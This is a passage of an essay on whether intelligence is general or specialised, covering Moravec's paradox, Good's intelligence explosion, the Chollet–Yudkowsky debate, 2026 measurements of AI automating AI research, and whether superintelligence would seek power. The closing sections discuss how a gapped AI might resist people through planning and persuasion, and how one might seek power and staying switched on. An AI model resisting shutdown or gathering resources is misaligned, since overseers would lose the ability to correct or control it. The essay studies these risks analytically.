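Part of that gap may arise because Naam estimates the horizons from a different index instead of measuring them, and because real work includes some tasks that nobody could complete. At METR's rate of doubling, a 33-fold gap is about a year and a half of progress. Naam thinks it will take much longer to close, because OpenAI's figure for real work grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. Either way, a number from well-defined programming tasks is a poor guide to how well a model does an ordinary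 day's work.

Uneven abilities count against the linear model, but they don't show that AI is unintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of an image-recognition program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. No person would make that mistake, so if intelligence were a single scale, it might show that the program was far below people. But people see the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, and nobody treats that as proof that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses come in combinations that people don't expect.

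### Moravec's paradox

Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. If intelligence were a single scale with babies near the bottom and mathematicians near the top, we would expect machines to acquire a baby's skills before an adult's.

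Moravec explained it by evolution. The parts of the brain that handle senses and movement evolved over about a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People are so good at seeing and walking that they don't notice how difficult these things are. His explanation fits Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. It also suggests that the time a person needs for a task is a flawed measure of its difficulty. A person recognises a friend in well under a second, but for decades no computer could do that reliably.

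The paradox mostly no longer applies to perception, because computers now recognise faces and speech very well. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that the company's driverless cars had been in far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have been.

Handling objects has been harder. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a successor to its laundry robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. This was an advance, but the robot still made many mistakes that a person wouldn't. The following year AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A person can learn to tidy a bedroom at six, so Moravec would have predicted roughly this order.

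Evolution may not be the whole explanation. Companies could train language models on a vast amount of existing text, but there was no comparable record of how hands move and what they feel. If this shortage is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly as companies collect more data. The paradox also has exceptions. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but people rarely cite such cases because they aren't surprising.

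### Does AI have to pass through a human-like stage?

Even on a single scale, a machine could reach the human level without resembling a person. A person who scores 60 at desk work and 80 at housework has the same average as a machine that scores 90 and 50, but the two would be useful for different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider comparing this to climbing a mountain, where hikers take different paths but all who reach the top pass the three-quarter mark. They reject the comparison because they don't think intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

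In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) thinks AI may surpass people without ever being much like them. She uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose cognitive abilities match those of a normal person. She calls chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people in some ways, such as how much text they can draw on, but have serious weaknesses that most adults don't. They would have to lose some of their strengths to become strict AGI, and she sees no reason why a designer would make a system worse just to satisfy a definition. Future systems could instead fix their weaknesses while keeping their strengths.

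This is a convincing argument against a human-like stage. It doesn't show that AI will skip AGI under the more common definitions, which only require a machine to be at least as good as people. A chatbot that kept its strengths but no longer had its weaknesses would meet those definitions.

It does make "human-level AI" awkward to forecast. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that most predictions were about when AI would reach human level, although it already far exceeded people in some areas. Someone who wants to know which jobs are at risk also needs forecasts of progress below human level, above it or largely unrelated to it.

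If "human level" means matching people at every cognitive task, the first machine to reach it will already be far better than people at most of those tasks. Machines overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in 1997, long before they could hold an ordinary conversation.

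## Does human specialisation make superintelligence less likely or less dangerous?

Machines may also overtake people at AI research before matching them at everything else. This would matter more than overtaking them at chess, because a machine that is good at AI research can help build its successor. The British statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In the passage quoted by the blog post *Good 1964*, he wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it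 under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, according to the collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

Good's definition requires a machine to be better than people at everything, but the first step of his argument uses only its skill at designing machines. A system that was excellent at AI research but bad at cooking could start the process of machines designing better machines. General ability matters later, because people would fall behind in everything only if some later machines were good at everything. A narrow designer might still be able to build those machines, just as engineers who couldn't have beaten Kasparov at chess built Deep Blue, which did.

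Good did not say how much each machine would improve on the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 20 points of ability. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 40 points. If each adds 10% more than the one before, the total gain passes 1,000 points after 19 redesigns and keeps growing until the machines reach some physical limit.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

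Chollet's 2017 essay gives several reasons to expect shrinking gains, besides its appeal to the no free lunch theorem. Yudkowsky quotes and answers them in his reply, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet thinks a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, an environment and a culture. He writes that children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn language when they return to civilisation, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thinks improving only the brain would help as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory.

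Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience, but not that it needs a great deal. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and was far better than any person after three days. He adds that humanity also taught itself, since it developed science without an outside teacher. On children raised in the wild, he argues that evolution had no reason to build in what almost every child could get from other people. Human vision needs light in childhood to develop properly, but that doesn't show that every possible visual system does.

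Go is an easy case because a program can play millions of games inside a computer and always find out who won. It can't run a clinical trial that way. But language models have weakened Chollet's argument by learning from human culture without having a body or growing up in that culture. They proved famous theorems in 2026, although robots are still clumsy in an ordinary bedroom, as he might have expected.

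Chollet also points out that no person has ever built an intelligence greater than their own. He argues that superhuman AI, if it arrives, will be the work of a whole civilisation, and that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky replies that AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything humanity had learned about Go, so a single system can sometimes do better than a civilisation. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He thinks this shows how inefficiently human brains combine when they can communicate only in words.

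Kasparov had learned chess from the same culture as his opponents, so the game doesn't show how far one mind can get alone. But AI doesn't have to work as one mind. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is more like a large research institute than a single researcher. Yudkowsky had written that it made little practical difference whether people pictured a hundred agents or one, as long as the agents pursued goals coherently.

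Chollet's argument from the history of science is easier to test. Better tools have long helped people make better tools, yet he thinks physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. He argues that as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work on narrower subjects, and that whenever one part of a system improves, another part holds the system back.

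Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames human bureaucracies. He also notes that every person has to learn from scratch, while software can pass on its knowledge by copying. He cites the world economy as a counterexample to the general claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. This answers the claim as Chollet stated it, but an economy that grows 3% a year takes 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. Yudkowsky also gives little evidence that bureaucracy is to blame, so neither man's account of science settles what AI would do.

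### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes several ways to track AI's part in building AI. According to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August and collaborated on over 90%. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised.

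Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though none of the work was fully autonomous, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The models may have misjudged their own part, and leading 26% of the work needn't mean producing 26% of the progress. But rating errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months unless Claude's standards also changed.

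The amount of code staff produce is an even weaker guide. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's attempt to measure progress itself. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

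Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The published estimate also relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Lewis is right that equal gaps on such an index don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability, "twice as fast" is less precise than it sounds.

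Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This is evidence against Chollet's view, but it covers only one company over a short period. METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

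Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the rate of progress. Part of that progress comes from bigger computers, so the part that comes from better methods would have to speed up more, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and computing equal importance,

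speed of finding better methods = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

If computing stays the same, doubling the rate at which methods improve requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

On these figures, researchers who work ten times as fast produce only about twice the overall progress, so Chollet was right that other parts of the process hold progress back but wrong to expect that this would cancel the benefit. In 2017 Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives about 32 times.

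People still choose most of the problems. In an experiment described in the newsletter *6/4*, Anthropic gave Claude records of real research, cut off just before the researcher made a mistake, and asked it what to do next. In 64% of cases, Claude Mythos suggested a better step than the researcher had taken. The experiment only included cases in which the researcher had made a mistake, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos has better judgement in general. The newsletter rates models as clearly worse than people at deciding which problems are worth pursuing.

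Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a similar date for fully automated self-improvement, but says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. We can't learn from extrapolation whether there will be any bottlenecks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

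### Is there room above the human level?

Some people instead conclude from human limitations that AI could go far beyond the human mind. If evolution fitted the brain to one way of life, they argue, there is no reason for the best possible mind to resemble a human one.

Chollet argues that if intelligence gave people great power over their circumstances, those with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike for this to show what greater intelligence could do. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex abilities are therefore common to the whole species, and Einstein had the same ones as other people. Yudkowsky also notes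 that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but humans reached the Moon.

This is a good answer to Chollet, but specialisation by itself doesn't show how much room there is to improve on human ability. A specialised mind can be close to the best possible at its speciality. People who drew short routes through ten points in Best's experiment were within 1.7% of the shortest possible route, so no superintelligence could do much better. A superintelligence also couldn't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because good play by both sides always ends in a draw.

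There should be much more room to improve on human performance in tasks that evolution did not prepare people for, especially those that strain working memory. AI research is probably one of these tasks. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection did not specialise people for building AI. If people are poor at it compared with what is possible, human specialisation makes Good's intelligence explosion more likely. Later gains could still shrink quickly, and AI might then stay only a little above human level for a long time.

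*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems, including by using technology. Much of modern humans' advantage over their Stone Age ancestors comes from techne, which supports Chollet's emphasis on culture. But AI can use human technology too, so it doesn't have to start from scratch to surpass both a human brain and a civilisation.

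Specialisation makes comparisons of overall intelligence harder, and without agreed weights for different abilities, "a thousand times smarter than a person" has no clear meaning. This difficulty matters less for practical questions. Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument that people may not be smarter than octopuses in any absolute sense, but notes that only people have nuclear weapons.

### Can a machine with gaps be dangerous?

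Schneider's "savant systems" could surpass people in important areas despite gaps in others. An AI that could break into almost any computer would be dangerous even if it couldn't fold a shirt, and one that could design better AI might soon close its other gaps.

Software can do damage without any general ability. In 1988 a program written by the student Robert Morris, which could do nothing but copy itself from computer to computer, disabled thousands of them, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. But people could study and remove the program, and it couldn't change its methods in response. To resist people for long, an AI would need a wider range of abilities, such as planning and persuasion, though not the full human range. It might also make up for abilities it lacked by paying people or using other programs.

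Gaps in ability can therefore make a system safer, but an odd failure doesn't reliably show what else the system can't do. In 2024 several leading chatbots gave 9.11 as greater than 9.9, even though they could write working programs. An accountant who made that mistake probably couldn't manage a tax return, but the same inference is much weaker for AI. Successes can mislead too, since a model that proves a hard theorem may be useless at planning a robbery. Testers therefore have to test for a dangerous ability directly to find out whether a model has it.

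### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun has a separate reason not to fear superintelligence. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. In their view, humans have that drive because high rank helped their ancestors, who were social primates, to reproduce. AI has no such history, so it needn't want power however intelligent it becomes.

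This argument makes good use of human specialisation and is probably right about the drive itself. But kindness and shame also evolved in social primates, so by the same reasoning an AI needn't have those either. An AI trained on human writing may pick up some of all three.

The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power helps with many other goals. AlphaZero shows this on a small scale. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and rewarded it only for the results of its games, yet it learned to protect its queen, because a queen is useful in most ways of winning. Outside chess, money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for most goals. In an online debate with LeCun in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off.

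LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He is right that the danger depends on the goal. A machine with a small job and plenty of resources gains little by seizing more, while one told to make as much money as possible could always use more resources. His answer assumes that designers can make the safeguards work. Good made a similar assumption in 1965, when he added the condition that the machine be docile.
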